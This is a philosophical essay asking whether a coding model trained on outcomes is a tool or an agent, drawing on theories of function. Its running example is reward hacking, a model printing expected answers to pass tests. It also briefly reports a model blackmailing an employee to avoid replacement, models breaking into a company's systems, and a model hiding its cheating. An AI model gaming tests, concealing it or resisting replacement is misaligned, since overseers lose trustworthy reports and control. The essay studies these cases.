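# Can an AI System Trained on Outcomes Remain a Tool?

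## What it means to be for something, and how AI systems are trained

Whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a tool or an agent is a question about purposes. Roughly, a tool is something whose activity people should judge only by the purposes of its makers or users. A hammer that bends nails is a bad hammer because carpenters want straight nails. An agent pursues goals of its own. People disagree about what being a tool or an agent requires.

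A coding model is a language model, a large network of numerical settings that produces text piece by piece. Engineers train it partly by trial and error. They give it a programming task with a set of automatic tests. The model writes a program, and a computer runs the tests. When the program passes, the training procedure adjusts the settings so that the model becomes more likely to write that way again. After many rounds, the model passes tests that it used to fail. One can describe the result as a tool that writes programs, much as a route planner finds routes, or as an agent that aims to pass tests and writes programs as a means to that end.

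The two descriptions usually predict the same behaviour. Their predictions differ when a program could pass the tests without doing what the user wanted, for instance by storing the expected answers and printing them. Engineers call this reward hacking. Such a program is a fault in the tool if the model is a tool for writing software, but a success if the model is an agent that pursues passing tests.

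Both descriptions depend on some idea of what the model is for. Philosophers have studied for half a century what it means for a thing to be *for* something. Their examples are mostly hearts, kidneys and kitchenware, but several of their distinctions apply directly to the coding model.

### Proper functions and system functions

A spoon is for stirring, serving and eating food. It can also lever the lid off a tin of paint, but that isn't what spoons are for. The philosopher Beth Preston makes the same point about plates, in an example that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* entry. Plates are for holding food, but they also work well as saucers under potted plants, and a stack of them will press the moisture out of tofu.

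Holding food is the plate's *proper function*. A thing's proper function is what it is supposed to do, which is determined by the history that explains why things of its kind exist. Catching water under a geranium is a *system function*, which is what a thing in fact contributes to some larger system. A system function doesn't depend on history, so the plate would keep the windowsill just as dry if plates had started out as roof tiles.

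Griffiths (1993) points out in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions* that ordinary speech distinguishes *having* a function from merely *functioning as* something. A bit of dirt stuck in a pipe may let water through in one direction and block it in the other. The dirt functions as a one-way valve but, unlike the valves in human veins, it is not for that. The difference is whether the effect explains why the thing is there. Veins contain valves because valves of that kind stopped blood from flowing backwards, whereas the dirt would have lodged in the pipe whatever it did to the flow.

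Larry Wright turned this thought into a formula in 1973. On Wright's account, the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Garson's *Function and Teleology* illustrates the idea with windscreen wipers, which are on the car because they remove water. A heart makes a throbbing sound as well as pumping blood, but only the pumping explains why there are hearts. The formula also makes it less puzzling to explain a thing by an effect that comes after it. A kidney's own future filtering cannot explain why it exists, but the filtering done by earlier kidneys can, because it kept the animals that had them alive long enough to breed.

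Wright's formula counts too many effects as functions, as Christopher Boorse showed in 1976 with the example of a leaking hose. Suppose a hose in a laboratory springs a leak and gives off a noxious gas. Every scientist who comes to seal it breathes the gas and passes out, so the leak stays. The leak is there because it knocks out scientists, and knocking out scientists is a consequence of its being there. Both halves of the formula hold, yet hardly anyone would accept that the leak is *for* knocking people out. Boorse raised the same objection using obesity, which can persist by making a person sedentary.

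Many philosophers concluded that helping to keep itself in existence is not enough to give a thing a function, and that selection is also needed. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) gives the best-known account of this kind. Roughly, an item has a proper function F when it was copied from earlier items, directly or through other copies, and it exists because those earlier items did F, thanks in part to the features that were copied. Millikan's later essay *Biofunctions* makes competition explicit by requiring that the lineage survived because items with the trait produced the effect more often than items without it. The leak in the hose meets neither condition, since nothing copied it and it did not win out over other leaks that were worse at incapacitating scientists.

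Functions that come from such a history of copying and selection are *direct* proper functions. Millikan also recognizes derived proper functions, which a new item gets from the purpose of whatever produced it, such as a designer's intention. The copying doesn't have to be genetic. Crawford Elder, another philosopher who explains functions through copying, compares cats' whiskers with floor lamps. Cats inherit whiskers because whiskers helped earlier cats get around in the dark, and households copy floor lamps from one another because the lamps do much the same for people.

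Millikan accepts an odd consequence of basing proper function on history. If scattered molecules came together by accident into an exact double of a living person, the lump in the double's chest would beat like a heart, but pumping blood would not be its proper function, because it is not a copy of anything. Many readers find this hard to accept. Millikan answers that the aim was to find what underlies the cases, as chemists did when they found that water is H₂O, rather than to describe how people use the word "function". A convincing look-alike can lack the underlying thing. If this is right, nobody could determine a coding model's proper function from its numerical settings alone, because two models with identical settings and different histories could be for different things.

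If a trait's function depends on its history of selection, we also need to decide which part of that history counts. The blind cave fish *Phreatichthys andruzzii* has the remains of an eye, but biologists don't regard them as a malfunctioning eye. Plants of the genus *Dalechampia* probably first secreted resin to deter herbivores and later came to use it to reward pollinators. To handle such cases, Griffiths and others define a trait's function by what selection has favoured in the recent past. A model that goes through several kinds of training in turn raises the same question about which stage counts.

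### Cummins's alternative and Preston's pluralism

Robert Cummins thought the search for history was misguided. *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) argues that scientists usually mention a part's function to explain how the whole manages to do something, rather than why the part is there. An assembly line can produce a car because its workers and machines each complete one simple task, in a certain order. A worker's function on the line is whichever of their many abilities we have to mention to explain the line's output. More exactly, a part has the function of doing something, relative to an analysis of one of the system's abilities, when the part can do that thing and the analysis correctly explains the system's ability partly by the part's ability to do it. The analysis has to be specified because the same worker may have one function in making cars and another in making vans.

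System functions in this sense are easy to find. For example, clouds have the function of making rain in an analysis of how soil stays moist. Cummins noticed that the appendix keeps people vulnerable to appendicitis, which sounds like a poor candidate for a function. Part of his answer is that an analysis is worth more when the parts' abilities are much simpler than the ability it explains and different in kind from it, and when the organisation of the parts accounts for much of that ability. Explaining the throbbing noise of the circulation by the throbbing noise of the heart does poorly on all three criteria. Garson adds that Cummins meant to describe a style of explanation, not a special class of objects, so it isn't a problem that the style could apply almost anywhere.

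Cummins also attacked the historical account directly. Some single-celled animals have a contractile vacuole, a small chamber that pumps out excess water and keeps freshwater species from bursting. Marine species have it too, although they have no excess water, and the explanation of its presence is almost certainly the same in both. Cummins inferred that what the vacuole does cannot be the reason it is there. The animal has a vacuole because it inherited a genetic plan that specifies one, and selection can only remove bad plans, not create good ones. Millikan replies that a thing can have more than one cause. If a trait helped an animal's ancestors survive, it helps explain why the animal exists, and so why this instance of the trait exists. Her reply seems right, but Cummins's point that selection does not produce the first instance of anything still stands.

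Preston argued in *Why Is a Wing Like a Spoon?* (1998) that artifacts have both proper functions and system functions. Preston uses Millikan's history of copying to account for proper functions and Cummins's analysis to account for system functions. The two accounts are compatible because they answer different questions. The history explains why there are plates, while the analysis explains what a particular plate is doing under a geranium. Millikan agrees that both notions are legitimate and complains that other writers keep treating the accounts as rivals. Griffiths combines them by identifying a biological trait's proper functions with the system functions it had in an analysis of how its bearers' ancestors survived and reproduced.

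This account of function is harder to extend from organisms to artifacts than it first appears. Preston's later paper *Biological and cultural proper functions in comparative perspective* argues that selection, as standard accounts describe it, does not correctly identify proper functions, and that biological fitness has no good counterpart in material culture. It proposes looking at how people actually reproduce and use things. Similar problems are likely when extending these ideas from simple artifacts such as spoons to trained networks.

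Pluralism still clarifies much about the coding model. Its system functions are easy to list once someone specifies the system. In a software company, it may draft code for human engineers to review, and for a student, it may do homework. But listing these functions doesn't show what the model is supposed to do.

### Why only proper functions allow malfunction

A can opener may be so badly made that it cannot open a can. Its function is still to open cans, which is why people call it a can opener and can call it defective. Millikan uses this example, along with that of a diseased heart that cannot pump, against every account of function based only on what a thing can do now. On Cummins's definition, a part has the function of pumping in a system only if it can pump there. A heart that cannot pump therefore lacks that function and cannot be failing at it. Cummins concedes in a footnote that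 people do say the function of a useless safety device is to prevent accidents, but this usage appeals to what a designer or user intended, and he sets it aside as foreign to the sciences.

Looking more closely at a system does not bring malfunction back, as Millikan's example of a washing machine shows. The machine cleans clothes, but it also rattles the dishes in the cupboard and warms the room. Its physical makeup does not determine which of these abilities to analyse, which inputs count, or whether a worn belt is damage or merely a change of state. The circuit diagram that comes in the box seems to answer these questions, but only because it shows how the makers meant the machine to work, and so brings in a purpose from outside. Without such a purpose, nothing counts as failure, so a cloud that passes over without raining has not malfunctioned.

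An item's proper function sets a standard for what it is supposed to do, and the item can fail to meet that standard. Millikan insists that this does not imply that meeting the standard is good. A landmine that fails to explode has malfunctioned, even though the people nearby are better off.

Anyone who calls it a malfunction when the coding model writes a program that merely prints the expected answers is assuming that the model's proper function is to write software that does what users ask. Someone who thinks its proper function is to pass tests must say that it worked perfectly. These two people could agree on everything the model contributes to the company that runs it and still disagree about whether it malfunctioned.

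### Having a function and having a goal

A heart is for pumping blood, but that doesn't make pumping blood the heart's goal, even in a sense of "goal" that requires no mind. Garson describes an account, popular from the 1940s to the early 1970s, on which a system has a goal when it can reach or maintain a certain state despite disturbances because its parts compensate for them. For example, the human body keeps the water content of the blood at around 90 per cent. When the level falls well below that, the muscles release more water into the blood, and when it rises well above, the kidneys remove more. A heat-seeking missile similarly corrects its course as its target moves. Philosophers call the two marks of such systems plasticity (reaching the same result from different starting points and by different means) and persistence (continuing toward it despite interference).

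A heart by itself does little of this. If a clot blocks an artery, the heart does not try another route. Its pumping contributes to what the whole animal does, and it is the animal that looks for another path to food when the first is closed. Tugby's *Teleology* gives a thermostat as a smaller example. The whole thermostat arguably has a goal, while the metal strip inside it has the function of gauging the temperature. Tugby defends a theory on which parts have functions because they contribute to a system's goals, but even on that theory, the strip does not acquire the thermostat's goal.

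One weakness of the account is that almost everything seems to have a goal if plasticity and persistence are enough. A pendulum comes to rest at the same point from any starting position, and a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl by many different paths. The account also does not easily cover systems that have a goal but never reach it. Some of its defenders respond that a goal-directed system must represent the state it is heading for, and that this representation must guide what it does. But philosophers dispute what representation is, and many explain it in terms of function.

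A heart has a function but no goals, a person has goals but no function, and a sheepdog has both, since breeders favoured dogs that herded well and the dog also has goals of its own, such as getting food. So a coding model with a proper function may still be more than a tool. But steering towards passing tests, and trying a second approach when the first fails, would not be enough to show that it is an agent in the working sense. The missile also steers, and most people would say that its goal belongs to whoever launched it.

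### Two ways to train an AI system

The trial and error that produced the coding model is only one of two broad kinds of training.

In *supervised learning*, the training procedure gives the model the correct output for each input. Suppose the input is the beginning of a textbook sentence, "The function of the heart is to pump", and the next word in the book is "blood". The model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The procedure then changes the model's settings slightly so that "blood" becomes more probable after those words. Repeating this over an enormous amount of text produces a model that can continue almost any passage, including computer code. Engineers use the same method with worked examples, which pair a request with a good answer for the model to learn to reproduce. In each case the correct output is fixed before the model produces anything, so the model's attempt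 has no influence on what counts as correct.

*Outcome-based training* strengthens whatever behaviour led to a good result, without specifying the steps. Reinforcement learning is its main form. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts a list of dates. The model writes sixteen different programs, and a computer runs each against the tests. The five that pass get a score, or *reward*, of one, and the other eleven get zero. The procedure then adjusts the model's settings so that it becomes more likely to write as it did in the five successful attempts and less likely to write as it did in the rest. This changes the model's *policy*, its learned disposition to produce particular outputs in particular situations. Nobody told the model to check for leap years or to plan before writing. Planning becomes more frequent if it went along with passing, and so does any shortcut that did.

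Today's leading models receive both kinds of training. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek describes how it combined them in a model that works through problems at length before answering. The developers started with a model that had learned to predict text. They then alternated supervised training on worked examples with reinforcement learning. For some of the programming problems, the reward depended on whether the model's code passed a set of test cases. The coding model in the opening example is thus a simplified version of a real system, and it too learned through both imitation and trial and error.

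Because of this mixed past, the dispute over tools and agents involves two questions. The first is what determines whether something is a tool: its makers' intentions, the history that shaped it, how it maintains itself, or the description that best predicts its behavior. The second is whether outcome-based training changes the answer. Someone who thinks makers' intentions are decisive can regard reinforcement learning as another manufacturing process, no more significant than the choice between casting a hammer head and forging it. But a stage of training that kept whatever passed the tests could be the most important fact about the model for someone who thinks history is decisive.

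## The view that makers and users decide

The most familiar view is that something is a tool because people made it, or use it, for their own purposes. Someone who finds a strange gadget in a kitchen drawer will ask the cook what it is for, or look up the manufacturer. Companies often apply the same standard. Artiga's *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* points out that many warranties cover only damage from proper use, so a customer who breaks a screwdriver by using it as a chisel may have no claim.

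The case for extending this view to AI is simple. The developers of the coding model chose outcome-based training because they wanted software that writes programs. They picked the tasks, wrote the tests and decided what would earn a reward. They would have discarded the model if programmers had found no use for it. Training gave the model abilities that nobody specified, but it is still for writing programs, just as bread is for eating even though the baker doesn't direct each yeast cell.

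Koslicki (2023) describes the general position in *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*. On this view, an artifact is what its original author intended it to be, where "author" means anyone responsible for creating it, from inventor to builder. Philosophers who hold this view disagree about how an intention gives a thing a purpose.

### How an intention gives a thing its function

Karen Neander argued in 1991 that intentional selection gives a thing its function at once, provided that the designer "believes or hopes" it will have a certain effect and selects it for that purpose. Natural selection, by contrast, took many generations to give birds' wings the function of flying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with a person who designs a hammer and another who drives in a nail with the heel of a shoe. Both people give their object the function of delivering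 a hard blow.

This answer works well for inventions. When Gideon Sundback made the first zipper, there were no earlier zippers whose success could explain it, yet it was already for fastening two edges together. An early version that jammed would have had the same purpose. Artiga adds the nazar, an eye-shaped amulet that people wear to ward off the evil eye. No amulet has ever done this, but it is still what the nazar is for. Both examples are hard to explain on an account that requires a record of successful performance.

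However, Neander's answer makes functions very easy to acquire. Nobody thinks that a soft-heeled shoe is defective because it cannot drive nails. If any user's intention is enough, it is hard to separate what a thing is for from what somebody once used it for. A criminal who used the coding model to write malicious software would give it that function just as fully as the company gave it the function of helping honest programmers. The account also leaves out functions that nobody intends. Artiga's example is a totem pole that strengthens a tribe's sense of identity, although no member put it up for that purpose.

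The maker's intention has a more limited role in Millikan's theory of derived proper functions. A chameleon may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has been before. The shade has no history of selection, but its derived proper function is camouflage, because the mechanism that produced it has the direct proper function of hiding the animal by changing its colour. Millikan treats human intentions as mechanisms too, with the direct proper function of bringing about what is intended. Someone who sets out to make a can opener therefore produces a thing whose derived proper function is opening cans.

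That holds even if the device works on an entirely new principle and cannot open a can. Millikan recalls the train brake that A. A. Milne's character Christopher Robin made with some string and called a very good brake that hadn't worked yet. He was right that it was a brake, and the joke, she observes, is that he called it very good.

The coding model fits this pattern. Its developers intended to produce a model that writes software, and they designed a training procedure to do so. The procedure gets its purpose from the developers, and the model's policy gets its purpose from the procedure, much as the new shade of brown gets its purpose from the mechanism in the chameleon's skin. On this view, a model that merely prints the expected answers has malfunctioned, even if it passes every test.

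Philosophers dispute whether derived functions are adequate for things that learn. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, quotes Garson's complaint that Millikan first denies direct functions to things that do not reproduce, then uses derivation to give them "functions of a lesser rank". The complaint concerns neural structures that an animal acquires during its life. Garson and the philosopher David Papineau think it problematic to explain the functions of these structures by derivation. If learning can give parts of a brain functions directly, perhaps it can do the same for a trained network. The model would then have one function from its training and another from its makers, and the two could differ.

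### Use plans

In *Produced to Use*, Houkes and Vermaas (2009) define a *use plan* as a series of considered actions that a person takes to reach a goal and that involves handling objects. To make coffee, for example, a person fills the pot with water, puts grounds in the filter, and so on. A thing has a function only relative to such a plan. Designing mainly consists of constructing a plan and communicating it to others, and sometimes also includes describing a new object that the plan calls for.

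Houkes and Vermaas call their account the ICE theory, after three elements: intention, causal role and evolution. Together these state when a person is justified in ascribing a function to an object:

- **Intention.** The person believes that the object has a certain physical or chemical capacity, and that the plan reaches its goal partly because of that capacity.
- **Causal role.** The person can justify both beliefs by some account of the object and how it works.
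- **Evolution.** The person has passed the plan on to others with an assurance that these beliefs are true, or has received the plan along with testimony that its designer held them.

"Evolution" here means that designers pass a plan to users, who pass it on to other users. It does not require competition or reproduction.

Aspirin tablets from the same box can have different functions, depending on the user's plan. A person who takes an occasional high dose is using a painkiller, while a person who takes a low dose every day to prevent heart trouble is using a blood thinner. Houkes and Vermaas keep functions from multiplying without limit by giving special standing to plans that society has institutionalised, usually because recognised designers created and communicated them. Following such a plan is proper use. This is why a screwdriver does not count as a paint-can opener, even though people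 often use one that way.

A use plan for the coding model might be to describe the program one wants, let the model write it, run it, and have an engineer check it before release. The criminal's plan is an alternative use, like opening a paint can with a screwdriver, and does not change what the model is properly for. The second element also makes the theory stricter than Neander's, because a company that merely hoped its model could diagnose rashes would not be justified in ascribing that function to it.

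Developers seldom know how a large network produces its answers, so they must justify their beliefs about it mainly by its results. This justification is weaker than the one an engineer can give for beliefs about a coffee pot. Good scores on a thousand programming problems support the belief that the model can solve similar problems. They are weaker evidence about new kinds of problems, or about how the model will behave when it could pass the tests without solving the problem.

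Hurshman's *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) argues from the same ignorance that engineers' intentions cannot give a component of an opaque network a function, because the engineers lack the necessary beliefs about what the component does. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) replies with the idea of *deployment functions*. An AI system's deployment function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, regardless of what its training rewarded. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training consisted of predicting the next word. A component's function is then whatever it does that contributes to the job of the whole system.

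This reply is modelled on Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans did not know these structures existed, but they wanted concrete that would survive the sea, and the minerals served that purpose. The example shows that makers can give a function to a part they know nothing about, but it less clearly favours intentions over history. If Roman builders kept using a recipe because harbour walls made from it had lasted, the minerals also helped explain why people kept making that concrete.

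The phrase "design, deploy or use" raises a further problem, because designers, companies and customers often want different things. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) lists four purposes that can diverge in an AI system: the training objective, the deployment objective, the objective of the institution running it, and the users' intentions. It treats AI systems as artefacts and describes their unintended behaviour as a structural feature of complex artefacts rather than as malfunction. Millikan's account of derived functions implies that such behaviour is malfunction, since it takes the designer's purpose as the standard. People who agree that makers and users decide may therefore still disagree about whether a given model has failed.

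### Whether purposes come before tools

Preston rejects the assumption in all these accounts that people first have a purpose and then give it to an object. She thinks it makes no sense to ask whether the human purpose or the proper function came first, because the same social process produces and reproduces both. Children who grow up among plates learn to want plates for their dinner, and some of them later make or buy plates. A person can intend to put a plate under a geranium only in a culture that has both plates and potted plants. Elder similarly claims that the history of a kind of object shapes the movements of the craftsman who makes the next one.

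Preston uses Millikan's direct proper functions but drops the derived ones. On this view, a truly new invention that doesn't work has no function. Preston accepts this, but most philosophers in the debate find it implausible.

Preston's point about where intentions come from is easy to confirm with the coding model. Its developers did not invent the goal of passing automatic tests. Programmers had used such tests for decades, and companies judged software by them, so a training procedure that rewarded passing seemed natural. But an intention can have a social origin and still determine what somebody builds, so her point is a weaker objection to the claim that makers decide than it may seem. Still, she does show that a developer's intention is shaped by the history of the technology and can change with it. As people come to rely on coding models for other tasks, both their purposes and the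 models' proper functions may change.

Artiga tries to combine intention with a history of reproduction. On his theory, an effect is a paradigm case of an artifact's function if things of that type were reproduced partly because they had that effect, and if someone in control designs, produces or intends to use this one for it. An ordinary hammer meets both conditions when the effect is driving nails. A zipper prototype meets only the intention condition, and the totem pole that unifies a tribe, though nobody intended it to, meets only the reproduction condition.

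### Recent arguments that AI is a tool

Some people who call AI a tool in public debate appeal to more than the purposes of makers and users. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) replies to the historian Yuval Harari, who had said on television that AI is an agent because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan distinguishes three ways of thinking about AI, as a competitor, a collaborator or a tool, and defends the last. On this view, people who use AI act on something to reach an outcome they have chosen, and the technology should stay firmly under human control. Margaryan adds that agents act with forethought and intention and can reflect on themselves and regulate what they do, and that machines currently cannot do these things.

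This argument combines a recommendation, that AI should serve human purposes, with a factual claim, that AI lacks forethought and reflection. The recommendation does not show that AI has no purposes of its own, just as the rule that guard dogs should obey their handlers does not show that dogs lack goals. The conclusion therefore depends on the factual claim. Margaryan does not discuss how developers train AI systems, or whether some kinds of training could produce forethought and reflection.

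Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, also argue from what AI systems cannot do. They discuss two incidents that many people took as signs of rogue AI: an Anthropic model that, in a test, blackmailed an employee to avoid being replaced, and OpenAI models that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In their view, language models are "plot extenders", which continue the course of events that the preceding text began. When a plan starts to go wrong, a person can ask whether it still makes sense, and by asking makes the plan their own. They argue that a language model cannot do this, and that giving it a body, tools or the ability to learn from outcomes does not by itself change that. They still regard the models as risky.

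If owning a plan requires the ability to question it, many animals do not own their plans. A terrier digging for a rat does not wonder whether the hunt is worthwhile, but few people would conclude that the hunt belongs to someone else. Archer and Suhendra may have identified what makes a person responsible for an action, but having a goal probably requires less.

The philosopher Tom Cochrane comes closer to the view that makers and users decide. *Do AI agents have minds?* (Cochrane, Information Age, 2026) accepts that AI systems devise complex and unexpected sub-goals, but argues that these are meaningless apart from the aims that humans set. A footballer may have the sub-goal of running past a defender, but this would be mere activity if the player were not also trying to score. For Cochrane, a program would need goals that do not depend on human aims to count as an agent. *AI systems do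 not (yet) have purposes of their own* (Shea, 2026) similarly concludes that present AI agents act for purposes imposed from outside, even when they pursue goals that do not match what people want. But Shea bases the distinction between imposed purposes and a system's own on how purposes arise in nature together with goal-directed behaviour, and he thinks that AI systems could in principle develop purposes of their own.

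A related argument concludes that a machine lacks agency because it is an artifact. *Machine Intentions* describes sceptics who ask how a robot could act of its own accord when its design specification completely determines its purpose and function. That premise may hold for a washing machine, but it is doubtful for a trained model, because the developers specify a procedure and a reward, and much of what the model does emerges only in training. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes this point by describing AIs as "grown, not crafted". One of its examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that cheated on programming problems and, according to users, sometimes hid the cheating, though neither Anthropic nor the users had asked for this behavior.

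Doing something nobody asked for does not make a thing an agent, though. A badly made can opener does things that neither its maker nor its user wanted. Hiding the cheating is better evidence of agency, since it suggests that the model's output depended on what the user wanted and worked against it. Even so, someone who thinks makers decide whether something is a tool could call the hiding an unusually complicated malfunction.

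### An antenna that selection designed

In March 2006, NASA launched three small satellites for its Space Technology 5 mission. They carried antennas whose shape no engineer had drawn. Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and Derek Linden had written a program that generated candidate antennas from simple instructions, such as "extend the wire" and "turn". A simulator calculated how well each candidate would send and receive signals at the mission's frequencies and in the required directions. The program dropped the poor candidates, then copied the better ones with random changes and combined parts of them. After many generations, it arrived at a wire that looked like a bent paper clip. When NASA changed the planned orbit and the first design no longer met the requirements, the team changed the scoring and evolved a new antenna in about a month.

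The antenna is strong evidence for the view that makers decide. Selection by results shaped it, and no human worked out why each bend was there, but it is obviously a tool and not an agent. Its purpose followed the engineers' purpose so closely that a new orbit led to a new antenna. Shaping a thing by its results therefore does not always produce an agent.

Still, the antenna example rules out only that crude claim. Selection determined the wire's shape but not what it would do in different situations, because a wire has no policy. Patrick Butlin, a philosopher who ties goals to learning how to act, could call the antenna a tool.

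The antenna also differs from the inventions that made Neander's answer attractive, such as the first zipper. A historical account seems to give the first thing of its kind no function, because it has no ancestors. Philosophers call this the *novel-prototype problem*. The maker's intention then looks like the only possible source of a function. The antenna was equally new when NASA launched it, but it had ancestors of a sort in the simulator's earlier designs. Its bends were there because similar bends had raised the scores of those designs. However, none of those designs had ever sent a signal, so a theory that requires earlier items to have performed the function might still not count them.

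The coding model has an even stronger claim to a history. Before any customer used it, it had written thousands of real programs, and their test results had shaped it. One could object that training adjusts a single network instead of copying successful ones, so it is not reproduction in Millikan's sense. But many theorists also accept that learning from feedback can confer functions. If they are right, training has already given the model a function, and the novel-prototype problem gives no reason to look for one in the developers' intentions.

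The best remaining argument that the makers decide is that they set up the selection to serve their own ends. The engineers wrote the scoring for the antenna, and the developers wrote the tests for the coding model. But breeders also set up selection to serve their own ends, and they often produce agents.

### Working animals

People have bred and trained dogs for their own purposes for thousands of years. A sheepdog's ancestors stalked, chased and killed prey as wolves do. Breeders favoured animals that stalked and chased but did not kill, and sheepdogs now use that behaviour to move sheep. Handlers then shape each dog's behaviour by rewarding what works. Dogs that search luggage for explosives often learn to do so because their handlers reward each find with a game with a ball. By any test based on the purposes of makers and users, these dogs are for herding sheep and finding explosives,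 but each dog also has goals of its own, such as getting the ball.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber calls domesticated plants and animals *biological artifacts*. They have both biological and cultural functions, and they usually perform each by performing the other. Even the fruit of seedless grapes, which look like a purely human product because they can no longer reproduce by seed, still attracts an animal that spreads the plant. That animal is now a person who takes cuttings. Sperber sees no sharp line between such artifacts and the products of nature. He also thinks information technology has made the usual notion of an artifact out of date, because people now surround themselves with things that can act on their own, beyond anything their creators intended.

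AI developers don't design the finished network, just as dog breeders don't design a dog's brain. Developers choose the starting point, the training and the reward, and keep what works, while breeders choose which dogs will mate. Anyone who rejects the comparison because breeders don't really make dogs would probably have to say that developers don't really make AI systems either.

A better reply starts with what the animal brings to its training. During the Second World War, the psychologist B. F. Skinner tested the limits of such training by trying to use pigeons to guide a bomb. A lens in the bomb's nose would cast an image of the ground ahead onto a screen, and a pigeon strapped in front of it would peck at the target. Pecks in the middle of the screen would keep the bomb on course, while pecks to one side would let more air through valves at that edge, producing a signal to steer back.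 Skinner later put three birds in the nose, so that two could outvote one that chose the wrong target. He trained the birds while they were hungry and rewarded them with grain.

The birds followed targets in aerial photographs and pecked steadily through noise and vibration. At the final demonstration for a government committee in 1944, a live pigeon tracked its target without a mistake. By Skinner's account, watching the bird mainly reminded the committee how far-fetched the idea was. The government ended the project that year, and no pigeon ever steered a real bomb. Six years later, Skinner tested birds he had kept, and some still pecked the correct target at once.

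A pigeon in the nose of the bomb would have been a component with a clear function, and Houkes and Vermaas could easily write down its use plan. It would also have been an animal trying to get grain, and it needed no idea of ships or war to behave as it did. Training succeeded because Skinner found a way to make the bird's goal serve the Army's.

Skinner's pigeon wanted grain before he trained it, but it is not obvious that the coding model wanted anything before its training. Training can adjust the model without the model wanting the reward or receiving anything. Working animals therefore show that an agent can serve human purposes, but not that a system without goals acquires them when developers train it on results.

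### Being both a tool and an agent

It is easy to explain how something can be both a tool and an agent if "tool" names a role and "agent" names a kind of thing. A brick that holds a door open is also a doorstop, because "doorstop" describes what somebody is using it for and "brick" describes what it is. Likewise, a sheepdog can be an agent that people use as a tool.

Aristotle wrote in the *Politics* that a ship's pilot has a lifeless tool in the rudder and a living one in the lookout. The lookout is useful because he watches the sea and decides when to shout. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle called a slave a living tool, but added that a master can be friends with a slave as a human being, though not as a slave. He was defending slavery, and his remark is terrible evidence about what anyone may do to people, but it shows that even he didn't think using someone as a tool determined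 what that person was.

AI companies have a similar reason to want tools that are also agents. Chai and Railton (2026) write in *Agency in Humans and AI* that agency can give AI systems and the people who use them capacities that passive systems lack. A model that can only answer questions is less useful to a busy programmer than one that can take over a task, find out why the first attempt failed and try something else.

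This reply preserves the claim that a trained system is a tool, but in a weaker form. In the strict sense, something is a tool if *only* the purposes of its makers and users count in judging how well it is doing. A working dog isn't a tool in this sense, because a dog that finds every bomb while suffering badly is not doing well. In the weaker sense, calling something a tool means only that people have given it a job. That may settle who is to blame if it does harm and whose instructions it ought to follow, but it doesn't settle whether the thing will follow them.

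If makers and users decide what counts as a tool, being a tool doesn't guarantee safety. Guide-dog trainers teach their dogs to disobey a command to step into the road when a car is coming. A badly trained dog might disobey for a worse reason, even though it was bred for the same purpose. Shepherds watch how a young dog behaves around sheep, keep it on a long line until it stops when told, and find another job for a dog that never learns, whatever its breeders intended. Developers who call a model a tool in the weaker sense need similar evidence about what it does, particularly where it could earn its reward without doing its job.

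## The view that learning from outcomes creates goals

Working animals have goals before anyone trains them. If training on outcomes can give a goal to an AI system that had none, the developers' intentions do not determine whether that system is a tool.

The argument that training can create goals starts from a comparison with natural selection. On this view, trial-and-error learning gives behaviour a function, much as selection gave hearts theirs. Patrick Butlin has added that one kind of learning also gives the whole system a goal.

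### How learning can give behaviour a function

One of a baby's cries is especially piercing and brings the baby's father more reliably than the others, so the baby comes to use it more. Garson thinks this is enough to give the cry the new function of attracting the father, since the baby keeps using it because it attracts him.

The argument for this view is that learning should create functions for the same reasons natural selection does. Garson argues in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2016) that philosophers tie functions to natural selection because selection explains why a trait is there, separates its function from its lucky side effects, and allows for malfunction. Learning does all three. A baby's piercing cry may also wake the neighbours, but that isn't why the baby kept it. The cry can also malfunction, for example if the baby goes hoarse.

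The coding model is a difficult case for this comparison, because training adjusts a single network and doesn't seem to copy anything. Millikan holds that each time an animal repeats a learned behaviour, it makes a copy of that behaviour. Garson doubts this and doesn't require copying. He defines a trait's function as the activity that led to its *differential reproduction* or *differential retention* in a population, meaning that the trait left more copies than its rivals or outlasted them.

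Connections between brain cells are his main example of things that outlast one another without reproducing. In experiments in the 1960s, researchers deprived newborn kittens of sight in one eye. Over the following months, most cells in one layer of the visual cortex came to respond only to the other eye. This did not happen in kittens deprived of sight in both eyes, so the active connections had displaced the unused ones, which had not simply withered.

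Without the requirement of copying, the theory could imply that almost anything has a function. Waves wear away the soft rocks on a beach and leave the hard ones, but nobody thinks that hardness is *for* resisting erosion. Garson replies that selection needs a population whose members affect one another's chances of survival, and one rock's survival usually makes no difference to another's. The philosopher Karen Neander then offered a counterexample, a pile of rocks that grind together in the surf, so that the hard ones help wear down the soft. Garson answers that each member of a real population interacts with many others, not just the few it touches. He has since admitted that his earlier statements of the theory created new puzzles.

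The coding model is a better candidate than the rocks because its ways of continuing a program compete for the same place, as the kitten's connections did. The probabilities it assigns to the possible next words must add up to one, so training that makes one continuation more likely makes others less likely.

Shea reaches a similar conclusion without a single formula, because he suspects that any formula broad enough to cover every case will also cover Boorse's leaking hose. *Functions for Representation* (Shea, 2018) lists the processes that can *stabilise* an output, meaning that the output's past effects explain why the system still produces it. These processes are natural selection, learning from feedback and, for living organisms only, helping the organism to survive. If a child learns to clap because a parent smiles, the clapping has the function of making the parent smile, regardless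 of what hands evolved to do. If a rat learns to press a lever that stimulates its brain's reward centres, pressing the lever also has a function, even though it does not help the rat survive.

*How to be a function pluralist*, by Garson, quotes with approval Millikan's 1984 claim that the function of a rewarded behaviour is to produce the reward. This suggests that the function of the coding model's ways of writing code is to pass tests. But a function of this sort belongs to a piece of behaviour, and something can have a function without having a goal, as a heart does.

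### Dretske's conditions for action

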